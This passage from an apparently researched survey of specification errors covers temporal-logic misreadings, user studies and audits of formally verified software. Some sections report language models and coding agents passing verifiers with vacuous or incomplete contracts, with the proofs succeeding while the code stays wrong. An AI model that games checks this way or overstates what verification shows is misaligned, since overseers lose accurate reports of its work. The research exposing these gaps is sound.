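| Blue is on, then off, and keeps alternating | G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) | Blue is both on and off in the second state |
| Blue is on in at least two states | F blue U F blue | Blue is on at least once |
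| Green is on for zero or more states, then off for good | G F ¬green | Green keeps going off, but may always come back on |

Software can find some of these mistakes. A consistency check rejects the formula for alternating, because no run satisfies it. Vacuity detection would show that the left half of "F blue U F blue" has no effect. But the other three formulas are consistent, and each accepts runs that its author meant to forbid. The formula about three states in a row even accepts a run in which red is on in the first three states.

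The "until" operator causes trouble of its own. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, use the example

¬cookie U homework-done

This formula requires that the homework gets done at some point and that nobody has a cookie before then. Many people overlook the first requirement and think the homework may remain undone forever. Half of the logic students in 2021 made this kind of mistake, as did nine of the eleven in 2022. Others believe the left side must become false when the right side becomes true, so that finishing the homework would make a cookie compulsory.

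Specialists in these errors can make them too. Greenman and colleagues list "G red U ¬red" as a common wrong answer and call it unsatisfiable, but it means that red is off in the first state. If red is off there, the right side is already true and the left side never has to hold.

Some mistakes appear only when a run ends, and every recorded log ends. In the version of LTL for finite traces, X p requires that a next state exists. The formula G(open → X ¬open), "whenever the doors are open, they are closed in the next state", therefore fails on a log that stops while the doors are open, even if the train operated correctly. In the later surveys, seven people described a similar formula, G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), without noticing that no finite run with a red light can satisfy it, since the light must be red again two states after each red state.

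These surveys presented short formulas without the tools a working engineer would have. Those tools might have helped, but Greenman and colleagues point out that a model checker won't reveal a misunderstanding if the system contains the same one. The surveys also gave respondents each requirement in a complete English sentence, so they measure how often translation loses a hazard that somebody has already thought of.

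### Choosing a template instead

Ready-made templates save people from writing formulas themselves. A template combines a pattern, such as "p always holds" or "t comes before p", with a *scope*, the part of the run where the pattern applies. Mondragon and Salamah's *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment* describes an early test with students, researchers and instructors from three American universities. After a 30-minute tutorial, the participants matched English requirements to templates using either the Specification Pattern System website or Prospec, a program that guides the user with questions and diagrams.

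One requirement concerned a train that must not enter a closed gate, and must keep its distance from the train in front, from the moment it applies maximum braking until it stops. Fourteen people chose the scope "between braking and stopping", and three chose the correct one, "after braking until stopping". If "safe" stands for both conditions, the two choices amount to:

- Between: G((braking ∧ ¬stopped ∧ F stopped) → (safe U stopped))
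- After … until: G((braking ∧ ¬stopped) → ((safe U stopped) ∨ G safe))

The "between" formula applies only if the train eventually stops. If the brakes fail and the train never stops, it can run through a closed gate without violating the formula. Fourteen people therefore left out the case in which the rule matters most, although the English sentence covers it.

The word "before" caused just as much trouble. For the requirement that a list must remove all its elements before it can be deleted, fifteen people chose a template that permits deletion forever once the list has been emptied, even if someone fills it again. Nobody chose the correct template. The same error occurs if "the doors must close before the train moves" is written as "¬moving U closed", which does not constrain the train after the doors first close.

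People did much better on the three requirements that apply throughout a run, with between eleven and fourteen choosing the correct template for each. But the answer key is not entirely reliable, because Mondragon and Salamah give "after … until" as the correct scope for a requirement about computer memory in one appendix and "between" in another, the same confusion as in the train example.

Prospec was also meant to help people notice incomplete descriptions. After each requirement, participants were asked on a form whether the English description was complete and what they had assumed. These questions come closest to a search for omissions, but the published counts cover only which template participants chose.

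### Does this specification guarantee a win?

An auditor usually has to judge everything that a specification permits, which is harder than translating one sentence. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 adults, drawn from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. The participants looked at a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue side wins if it fetches the flag and brings it home without being caught by the red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 game positions, each with an STL specification of blue's movements, and chose one of three answers:

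- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

A specification that permits a losing plan contains an omission.

On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This bias is especially harmful in an audit, because auditors would miss the specifications that need repair.

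Participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. The specifications' length and nesting had no significant effect either, though all were short (17 to 49 symbols).

Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An organisation therefore can't rely on an expert reviewer's confidence to decide which specifications need a second look.

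Thirteen experts are too few for firm conclusions about experts, and people who check formulas for a living may do better on a system they know. But the game was easier than a real audit in one respect, because participants knew exactly what counted as a loss. An auditor of train doors also has to work out what could cause harm, such as the river.

Siu and colleagues also searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 for papers claiming that temporal logic makes a system's behaviour interpretable to people. They found 25, none of which tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. Earlier experiments studied Z, another specification language. In one, Vinter found that trained computer scientists often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, especially when a formula mentioned real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

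### Practice and tools

A natural remedy is to have people work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried this with 55 adults and a simpler game, where a robot must reach a target within 30 steps without ending up next to an opponent. Participants judged whether each of ten specifications was valid, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

One group only gave answers. The other two had to support each answer with examples, either three winning runs for "valid" or one losing run for "invalid". All of these runs were supposed to satisfy the specification, and in one of the two groups, software rejected any that didn't.

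| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although the extra work roughly doubled the time taken. The figures exclude eight people who had stopped trying. A third of the runs built without feedback broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and one session may be too short for practice to have an effect. Scores were higher than in the earlier experiment, but this doesn't show progress because participants now chose between two answers rather than three.

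Some people built correct examples and still reached the wrong verdict. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were *more* likely to have built runs that satisfied it. They had found three winning runs, which is easy even when a losing one exists. One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot wanted to be caught, then checking whether the rules allowed it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and testing whether lawyers or compliance officers, who do this for a living, are better at it than logic specialists.

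Some tools are now designed to prevent the known mistakes. The Brown group used its catalogue of misconceptions to build the LTL Tutor, an interactive learning program. It also persuaded the developers of Alloy, a modelling language, to change the syntax. Students had written "Red after (not Red)", using "after" as in English, and Alloy treated the space between "Red" and "after" as "and" without warning. The same line now produces an error message.

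Other tools show what a formula means. *STL Debugger* displays example signals for a formula, so its author can compare them with the intended behaviour and revise the formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that STL Debugger helped even authors with a background in logic to formalise dangerous traffic situations. This is encouraging, but it is a self-report rather than a controlled comparison.

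For an audit, the most useful examples would be runs that satisfy the formula and still end badly. Hurley and colleagues propose, but did not test, using software to generate varied runs that only just satisfy the specification. This is possible because STL can measure by how much a run satisfies a formula.

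## Language models as writers and auditors of specifications

Researchers now use language models to write specifications and to search existing ones for gaps, both of which people find hard. This work requires two easily confused abilities. The first, which nearly all the measurements concern, is completing a specification for a familiar kind of program, for instance by stating that the largest number in a list must be in the list. The second is naming a hazard that neither the text nor the code mentions, like the river under the train.

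### Three levels of "verified"

Most of the experiments use small programs with a *contract*, which consists of a precondition that restricts the inputs and a postcondition that the output must satisfy. A verifier such as Dafny checks the code against the contract. If a language model writes both the code and the contract, it can pass the check with a contract that requires very little.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three levels of success, using a method that should return the largest number in a list:

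1. The verifier accepts the program. Suppose a separate specification defines a predicate, MaxCorrect, that is true only of the right answer, but the method has no postcondition. Dafny accepts the method whatever number it returns, because there is nothing to prove about the result.
2. The postcondition refers to the written specification. Suppose the method now promises MaxCorrect, but the predicate only requires a number that isn't negative. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the method returns 0, and Dafny accepts this too.
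3. The specification captures what the user wanted. MaxCorrect would have to require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. Testing for this takes examples of right and wrong outputs.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another group's pipeline, in which a model writes a program in Dafny to be translated into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 5.3 per cent had a postcondition, and 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a predicate or function from the specification.

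Vempaty and colleagues blame the way of counting rather than the pipeline. The pipeline's prompt contains an example method with no postcondition, followed by some expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model may have copied the example's form. Vempaty and colleagues also caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a named predicate. A method that states directly that its result is twice its input fails their check, while one that uses a named predicate that is always true passes. This caveat affects few programs, since 94.7 per cent of those accepted had no postcondition. Most of the programs were correct (92.6 per cent of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests), but the proofs did little to establish that.

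Their own pipeline rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) still failed hidden tests, though some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from a faulty test. Even correct programs often had deficient contracts. A separate check turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. In the second set, only 535 of the 1,316 programs that verified and passed their tests (40.7 per cent) also passed this check and a comparison of preconditions.

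### Conditions that models leave out

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, built a benchmark of 189 tasks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They describe several contracts in which OpenAI's o4-mini left something out:

| Task | Omission | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers stored as lists of digits, last digit first | The result must have no leading zeros | [2, 1, 0], which stands for 012, counts as correct |
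| For each number in one list, find the next larger number in another | Neither list has repeats, and the second contains the first | The program must also handle inputs outside the task |
| Find the smallest one-digit prime that divides n, or return 0 | The special case n = 0 | The contract requires 2 where the right answer is 0 |

The second omission, a missing domain assumption, tends to be easier to notice because a verifier may reject a good program for mishandling inputs that the assumption would have excluded. The first is harder to notice because every correct program still satisfies the contract, as do some incorrect ones.

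OpenAI's o3, the best of the 2025 models in this test, wrote sound and complete contracts for 52.3 per cent of the tasks. Seeing the correct code did not help o4-mini, which scored 51.0 per cent without it and 50.6 per cent with it.

In *VerusEval*, a much larger comparison, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,716 files that language models had generated for 762 tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One task is to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract requires the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection, so given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it permits the answer [9].

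Verus accepted about half of the files. Of the 7,081 accepted files that Wang and colleagues could assess, 42.3 per cent passed all three further checks, which look for vacuous contracts, run test cases and compare the contract with a reference. The checks flagged 53.5 per cent, but more than half of the flags mean only that Verus failed to prove a logical relation to the reference, which can happen with a good contract. About a quarter of the accepted files have a counterexample or a proof of vacuity. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, so newer ones may do better. A higher acceptance rate didn't reliably mean better contracts. In one workflow, DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points above Llama's, with no clear difference in how well their contracts matched the references.

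Wang and colleagues also measured how well test cases detect an omission, by weakening contracts that they had proved equivalent to the reference. The tests detected 163 of 224 deletions of a postcondition clause (73 per cent) and 27 of 35 for preconditions. These rates are probably optimistic for an audit, because the reference contract was used to determine which outputs were wrong, and an auditor looking for an unknown omission has no such reference.

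The references had omissions too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references, and reviewers identified 36 of them as probably defective, 20 because a guarantee was missing. One reference for finding the minimum of an array did not require the minimum to be an element of the array, but all eleven accepted contracts for this task, from five models, did. After Wang and colleagues added this requirement to the reference, ten of the eleven contracts were equivalent to it.

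A promising way to audit a specification is to have several models write it independently, then examine any clause that their versions share but the official version lacks. This worked here because every programmer knows what a minimum is, and every model trained on programmers' code learns the concept. Like any comparison of candidate specifications, the method cannot reveal a hazard that every candidate omits.

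### Certifying what a specification leaves open

Comparing a specification with a reference is unreliable if the reference is flawed. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a reference by checking whether a specification allows exactly one output for each valid input. They call the specification *strong* if it does, and *weak* if it allows more than one output for some valid input. Their tool produces evidence for either verdict that anyone can recheck with Dafny.

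To show strength, the tool writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input and claims that the two results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call only from the method's contract, without looking at its code. If Q(x, y) means that the postcondition allows output y for input x, Dafny therefore has to prove, for every valid x,

Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) → y₁ = y₂

The tool shows that a specification is weak by making small changes to the method's code, keeping the versions that still verify, and searching for an input on which one of them gives a different result from the original. One method in a published benchmark calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, it returns 462. The benchmark had labelled this method's specification strong, but the tool found that a method that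 always returns 0 also verifies, because the postcondition only requires a non-negative result.

Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, 91.3 per cent of them automatically, and found 3,323 of the specifications weak. Among the single-method files of one benchmark, VeriEquivBench, 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Researchers who use such labels to judge a model's specifications therefore often reward incomplete ones.

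However, a strong specification isn't necessarily safe. Suppose a specification requires the train doors to open exactly when a passenger presses the button and the train is stationary. It is strong because it determines the output for every input, but it requires the doors to open even when the train is stopped above the river. A correct specification can also be weak, in that it allows more than one output. For the task of finding the shortest list in a collection, a good contract should allow either answer when two lists tie for shortest.

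### Finding gaps in protocol standards

Auditing begins with a specification that somebody else wrote, often in prose. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines the standards for 5G mobile networks, which define the format of messages formally but describe in English how equipment should respond to them. A valid message can therefore arrive in a situation for which the text gives no clear instruction.

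They treat a protocol as a set of communicating state machines. For a state s and a message m that can arrive in it, let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the standard allows. If the set is empty, the standard has a *gap*. If it has two or more members, the standard has a *fork*. Gaps and forks can occur in four places:

- Trigger: does this message cause a response in this state at all?
- Effect: what are the new state and the reply?
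- Ordering: which of several possible steps comes first?
- Eventuality: does a step, such as sending a response, ever have to happen?

Ordering and eventuality correspond to the formal distinction between safety and liveness.

SpecLens gives a language model one procedure from the standard at a time instead of building the whole state machine. It prompts the model separately about single steps and sequences of steps, and requires a concrete run that leads to each problem. Ordinary code then compares the possible readings and discards problems for which every reading has the same visible result.

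With GPT-5.4 mini, SpecLens produced 197 findings on 36 procedures. Either both human experts or a review of existing code supported 185 of them (94 per cent), and the experts jointly rejected only two. Across all the models used, 60 findings led to different behaviour in two independent implementations. In one case, the network tells a base station to release several data sessions, one of which is no longer active. One implementation releases the active ones and keeps the device connected, while the other disconnects the device.

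Dang and colleagues also gave entire standards to two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and let them work as they liked. Only 244 of the models' 530 findings (46 per cent) were genuine. In 185 cases, the models mistook freedom that the standard deliberately grants for an omission. The two percentages come from separate assessments, so the gap between them is approximate but too large to dismiss.

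Overall recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the problems in these standards. In a check on four procedures, Claude Opus 5 fully recovered 14 of 36 SpecLens findings, but this only compares one method with another. When three models ran the same pipeline, only 5 to 17 per cent of the issues were found by all three, and 28 to 54 per cent by at least two, depending on how strictly issues are matched. About half or more of the issues therefore came from only one model each, which suggests that a fourth model would find others.

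SpecLens in effect automates one of the completeness criteria that Leveson and colleagues drew from accidents, which requires every state to have a defined response to every possible input. The models have to find a combination of state and message that the standard's authors overlooked, which goes well beyond completing a textbook contract, but those states and messages are already in the standard. SpecLens could not find the bridge hazard in a door specification with no concept of a platform, because none of the specification's states would represent it.

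### Writing specifications to find bugs

Other researchers have agents write a specification for existing code and look for places where the two disagree. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, by Katsura, Memarian and Sewell, does this for pKVM, the Android hypervisor, which is software that keeps virtual machines apart. It starts from the framework in *Ghost in the Android Shell*, by Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025), where the specification is a program, so software can compare its results with the hypervisor's during a run. An agent based on OpenAI's Codex wrote and refined such specifications in C for a recent version of pKVM.

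The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs. Some violated the intended rules about who owns a page of memory, and some could leak a guest's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's own. The experiment took less than a month of human work. There were no false alarms among the bugs that the agent called serious, but that figure doesn't cover its other reports, and Katsura and colleagues give no recall. This is still an impressive result for security-critical software already in use. It shows that an agent can write down rules precisely enough to catch code that breaks them, but pKVM's designers had already decided what the ownership rules should be.

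Writing specifications seems to help language models find bugs. *Specula* (2026) describes agents that write models of system code in TLA+ and refine them with feedback from running the code. These agents found 62 bugs, while two simpler agents with the same prompts found two and three. One of the 62 was an omission in a program that notified every dependent component when it set up a service but none when it shut the service down. The project had no test for shutting down. *FM-Agent* (2026) reports 522 new bugs found using machine-written specifications of individual functions. In one compiler it found 339, compared with 57 when a language model simply judged whether the code met its specification.

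Agents can write the domain assumptions as well. In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a program that generates every sequence of calls a well-behaved client could make, and another writes temporal-logic rules about the order of calls. A proof about the generated sequences should then hold for all such clients. If the generated sequences wrongly exclude one that real clients use, the proof will not cover any bug it triggers. *Pre-QED* refines the order rules with spot checks and a language model's judgement, so the refinement depends on the checker recognising what is missing.

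### Hazards that neither text nor code mentions

Hazard analysis comes closest to testing the second ability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, built a benchmark from 3,000 car-industry cases in which certified engineers had carried out the hazard analysis and risk assessment that ISO 26262 requires. They set aside 1,000 of the cases for testing and compared nine language models. The ISO 26262 method differs from STPA, but it also links a malfunction to possible harm. All the cases concern a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The model receives the malfunction, the resulting hazard for the vehicle, and a scenario with details such as the road, weather and speeds. It then describes the dangerous event and the people at risk, and rates the risk.

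Another language model scored the descriptions against the engineers' on a scale from 0 to 1, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. But no model scored above 0.20 on the chain of events that makes the scenario dangerous. This fits poorly with the paper's summary that models often produce plausible hazard narratives. A main cause of the low scores was that the models left out critical details of the scenario that were in the input.

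The best score for the risk class was 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms and weights every class equally. The misses are more worrying. When the engineers had assigned a case to a safety class, the models wrongly chose the category without special safety requirements 14.9 per cent of the time. When prompted to write out their reasoning first, they made this error 41.0 per cent of the time.

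There is less evidence on STPA itself. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy when language models complete parts of analyses that engineers and researchers had built, but in those tasks people have already supplied much of the analysis. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) applies repeated, independent queries to STPA and combines the answers, which reduces omissions. However, a method designed to stay faithful to one document is poorly suited to naming hazards that the document leaves out. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the analysis software itself and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the results. Tampering matters to an auditor who relies on such a tool, because a false description can hide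 a hazard from every later step.

None of these studies tests whether a model can name a hazard after all trace of it has been removed. A suitable experiment would take an expert hazard analysis, delete one hazard along with every label, variable and line of code that hints at it, and ask the model what is missing. It would also have to count false alarms, since a model that lists 500 hazards may well include the deleted one. The model might also reproduce the deleted hazard from published accident reports. That would still help an auditor, who needs to find hazards missing from the specification even if they are known elsewhere, but it would help less with a new kind of machine that has not yet had any accidents.

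## Audits of formally verified software

Since 2017, several groups have audited software with machine-checked proofs, looking for errors the proofs missed. Specialists or AI agents wrote the software's specifications with access to verifiers, and much of the software is in use.

A proof relies on many things that it doesn't establish, which together form the *trusted computing base*: the specification, the proof tools, the surrounding unverified code, the operating system and the hardware. An error can get past a proof in four ways:

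| Class | What goes wrong | Example with train doors |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted or wrong specification | The proof succeeds, but the specification permits something harmful | No formula mentions platforms |
| False assumption about unverified parts | Verified code depends on a part that doesn't behave as assumed | The software that drives the door motor loses commands |
| Faulty tool | The verifier accepts a program that breaks its specification | The prover crashes and the build program reports success |
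| Code never verified | The error is in a part that no proof covers | The display in the driver's cab freezes |

The false-assumption and never-verified classes both cover errors in code without a proof. An error belongs to the first class if verified code depends on the faulty part, and to the second if not.

### Seven lines of IronFleet

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one fails. The auditors found 16 bugs and attributed two to specifications, three to verification tools and eleven to the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. They found none in the protocols that keep the servers consistent.

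One of the two specification bugs, the clearest omission in any of these audits, concerns *exactly-once* execution, the guarantee that a server carries out each client request only once. A client that gets no reply can't tell whether its request or the reply was lost, so it sends the request again. The network may also deliver the same message twice. If the request is "add one to the counter" and the server carries it out twice, the total is wrong. Servers therefore usually number each client's requests and skip any they have already handled.

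IronFleet's servers removed duplicates correctly, but its specification didn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated this by changing seven lines of the program to switch off the removal of duplicates, and the verifier still accepted it.

The auditors also confirmed the gap without changing the program. IronFleet comes with a small counter application that has its own specification. They combined this specification with IronFleet's and proved, with the same verifier, that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

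IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not guarantee exactly-once execution but did not consider this a bug. The specification was meant to guarantee *linearizability*, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like one machine handling one request at a time. The developers did not understand linearizability to include exactly-once execution. They said that they had known about the gap and that the application running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. In response to the report, they documented the gap in a source code comment.

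Fonseca and colleagues still count the gap as a bug, because applications generally depend on such a library to remove duplicates and would produce incorrect results if it didn't. The gap wasn't obvious at first even to them. The developers' definition is defensible, but a programmer who had read only that IronFleet was proved linearizable could easily have relied on a guarantee that the proof didn't give. A later maintainer could also have broken the removal of duplicates, and the code would still have passed verification. The new comment helps the programmer, but verification would catch the maintainer's mistake only if the specification were stronger.

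### Negative testing

The patch suggested a general method, which Fonseca and colleagues call *negative testing*: damage the program deliberately and see whether the verifier notices. Their tool works as follows:

1. The developer names the functions to test and sets a limit on the number of changes to each.
2. The tool picks places in the code at random and disables something there. It can change the value of part of a condition, prevent an update to a data structure, or turn a whole statement into a comment.
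3. The verifier checks the changed program.
4. If the program still passes, the tool has found something that the code does and the specification may not require. A person decides whether that matters.

To find changes that switched off the removal of duplicates and still verified, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts on one IronFleet function, 377 on another and 8,015 on a third. The search can take this long because the program has to match an intermediate layer of the proof that describes the protocol. Changing only the program or only the protocol layer breaks the proof, so the tool has to find matching changes to both. For the same reason, the coverage analysis of Tomb and Joshi, which lists the facts that a proof used, would probably have counted the code that removes duplicates as necessary.

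Negative testing finds behaviour that the programmers included but the specification omits. For example, it could reveal an interlock that keeps train doors shut on bridges even though no formula requires it. If the programmers never thought of bridges either, negative testing would miss the hazard because there would be no interlock to disable.

### Specifications that somebody got wrong

Most of the other specification errors in these audits are failed attempts to state a requirement that the author had in mind. Chapar, for instance, includes a sample program in which one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. Anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check this, but after finding the message, it checked for the message again instead of the photo. That check could never fail, so verifying the program established nothing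 about the photo.

Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, found several errors of this kind in aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures from Amazon Web Services. Amazon's engineers had written 169 small proofs covering more than 20,000 lines of code. They wrote the specifications in C so that any developer on the project could read them. Over a year, Priya and colleagues moved all 169 proofs to another verifier, SeaHorn, and added vacuity detection, which here meant testing whether the program can reach each final check. Their appendix describes seven errors, five of them in specifications.

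Vacuity detection found one of the five directly. In a proof about a priority queue, the condition guarding a check used "and" instead of "or", so the program never reached the check. Amazon's own coverage report had shown that this line never ran, but the error remained for at least two years.

Vacuity detection led indirectly to another error, in the rule that defines a well-formed byte buffer. A buffer has a capacity, a length that records how much of the capacity is in use, and a block of memory. The memory must be at least as large as the capacity, but the rule only required it to be at least as large as the length. A buffer with a capacity of ten bytes, a length of zero and no memory therefore counted as well formed. The mistake made the rule weaker, so every correct buffer still satisfied it, and the unit tests that used it passed. Priya and colleagues had first assumed that a program's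 requests for memory always succeed, and vacuity detection flagged some checks as pointless under this assumption. When they allowed requests to fail, one of the proofs failed with a counterexample. Their report led Amazon to review all its proofs of this type, which uncovered numerous further problems.

The remaining three specification errors were found in other ways. One involved a multiplication that should report when its result is too large to store, but the specification tested whether *adding* the two numbers would give too large a result. To save time, the proof covered only cases where the first factor was zero or the largest possible number, and for those two values the wrong test never failed. When Priya and colleagues removed the restriction, the proof failed. Amazon repaired the test by comparing the multiplication with a function built into the verifier. But during verification,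 the library replaces its own multiplication with that same function, so the repaired proof doesn't check any of the code that customers run.

An error in a specification can also cause no harm until somebody changes the software. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes an error in CompCert's formal definition of C. For variables that occupy only a few bits of a machine word, the definition treats some values as undefined even though the program has just written them. Somebody could add an optimisation that replaces such a value with an arbitrary one, prove the optimisation correct, and make CompCert miscompile valid programs. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation that does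 this. Like IronFleet's specification, the definition would not protect against a future mistake.

### Requirements missing from the proof

In two further cases the code itself was wrong and the specification didn't forbid the error. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI coding agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. The verifier proved 49,280 claims about the collection. For a few components, such as the hash functions, the proofs show that the code computes the right result. For the network protocols and all the schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they show only that the program will not fail while running, for example by reading beyond the end of an array.

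FrodoKEM, one of these quantum-resistant schemes, is a method for agreeing on a secret key. One of its steps packs a message into a list of numbers, and how many bits go into each number depends on the security level. The agent's code always packed two bits, which is correct only for the lowest level. Every proof succeeded, and the code passed the standard test examples for the lowest level. Only the examples for the higher levels exposed the error. The specification had omitted the requirement, since none of the properties proved for FrodoKEM concerned the number of bits. Philipp instead presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification.

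The other case concerns SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. The SSH standard defines each session key as a hash of several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Again every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with another program also succeeded, because it doesn't depend on the session key, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

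A fuller specification might not have helped if the agent had written it, since an agent that misreads the standard when writing code may misread it the same way when writing the specification. Test examples and independent implementations are useful because they don't depend on the agent's reading of the standard. Philipp also proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the text, so that a swapped field would make a proof fail.

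### What the proofs assumed about everything else

All eleven of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in shim layers came from a mismatch between what the verified code expected of its surroundings and what it got. Five of them show the range:

| System | Assumption | What can happen instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | The request arrives in pieces | The server crashes |
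| Verdi | Every entry in the log on disk is complete | The server fails in the middle of writing one | The server crashes every time it tries to recover |
| Verdi | A saved copy of the data that won't open doesn't exist | Too many files are open at that moment | The server restarts as if earlier operations had never happened |
| Verdi | The program never runs out of stack memory | A server that has fallen over 500,000 requests behind asks to catch up | The leading server crashes |
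| Chapar | The network delivers each message exactly once | The network delivers an old message again | An old value overwrites a newer one |

Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang, a serious failing in systems meant to keep a service running. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs of this kind.

Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in their formal model hold. This is correct, and it fits Jackson's E, S ⊢ R, in which a requirement R follows from domain assumptions E and a specification S. But Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose, repeat or reorder messages, so the program violated an assumption on which its proof depended.

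False assumptions of this sort are relatively easy to test for, because an auditor can simulate the misbehaviour. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats messages, interrupts disk writes, returns spurious errors, and checks the specification and the verifier. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The shim layers and similar interfaces are typically a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base, so an auditor can test them thoroughly.

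CompCert contained false assumptions too, although most of them seem to have been harmless so far. The verified part of the compiler produces some shorthand instructions, which unverified code expands into real ones. The expansion may overwrite some of the processor's registers, which hold values during a calculation, and a file in the formal proof lists which ones. On three types of processor, these lists were incomplete. The lists are assumptions because they describe what unverified code does, though Monniaux and Boulmé call the errors specification bugs. The errors apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing in those registers that it would need later. If it had used a common optimisation that leaves a function's return address in its register, the errors could have led to wrong code on two of the processors, and all the proofs would still have succeeded.

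A version of CompCert for the KVX processor modeled the processor incorrectly. On the KVX, a read from an invalid address can return zero instead of an error. The formal model counted every address outside a program's own data as invalid, but the processor accepts some of those addresses, so a read just past the end of a block can return whatever is stored there. The developers corrected the model so that the proof can no longer rely on such a read returning zero.

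Several projects had problems with memory. CompCert's proof assumes that requests for memory always succeed, so a verified optimisation could in principle delete a programmer's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does. Priya and colleagues at first made the same assumption in their own model.

A more dangerous memory error was found in the software beneath lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof language Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on kirancodes.me, describes using a Claude agent to attack lean-zip by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. The author first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified. Sixteen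 fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times.

An audit found an overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then tries to read up to n bytes into this 23-byte block and overwrites the memory after it. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this. The error affected every version of Lean 4 until then, so every proof about a Lean program that handles byte arrays had relied on a false assumption.

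Verifiers sometimes replace a function with a simplified stand-in to save time, which adds another assumption. In aws-c-common, the stand-in for the function that deletes a table entry did not reduce the entry count. Priya and colleagues noticed this when they put the real function back and the count became negative.

### Verifiers that report success too easily

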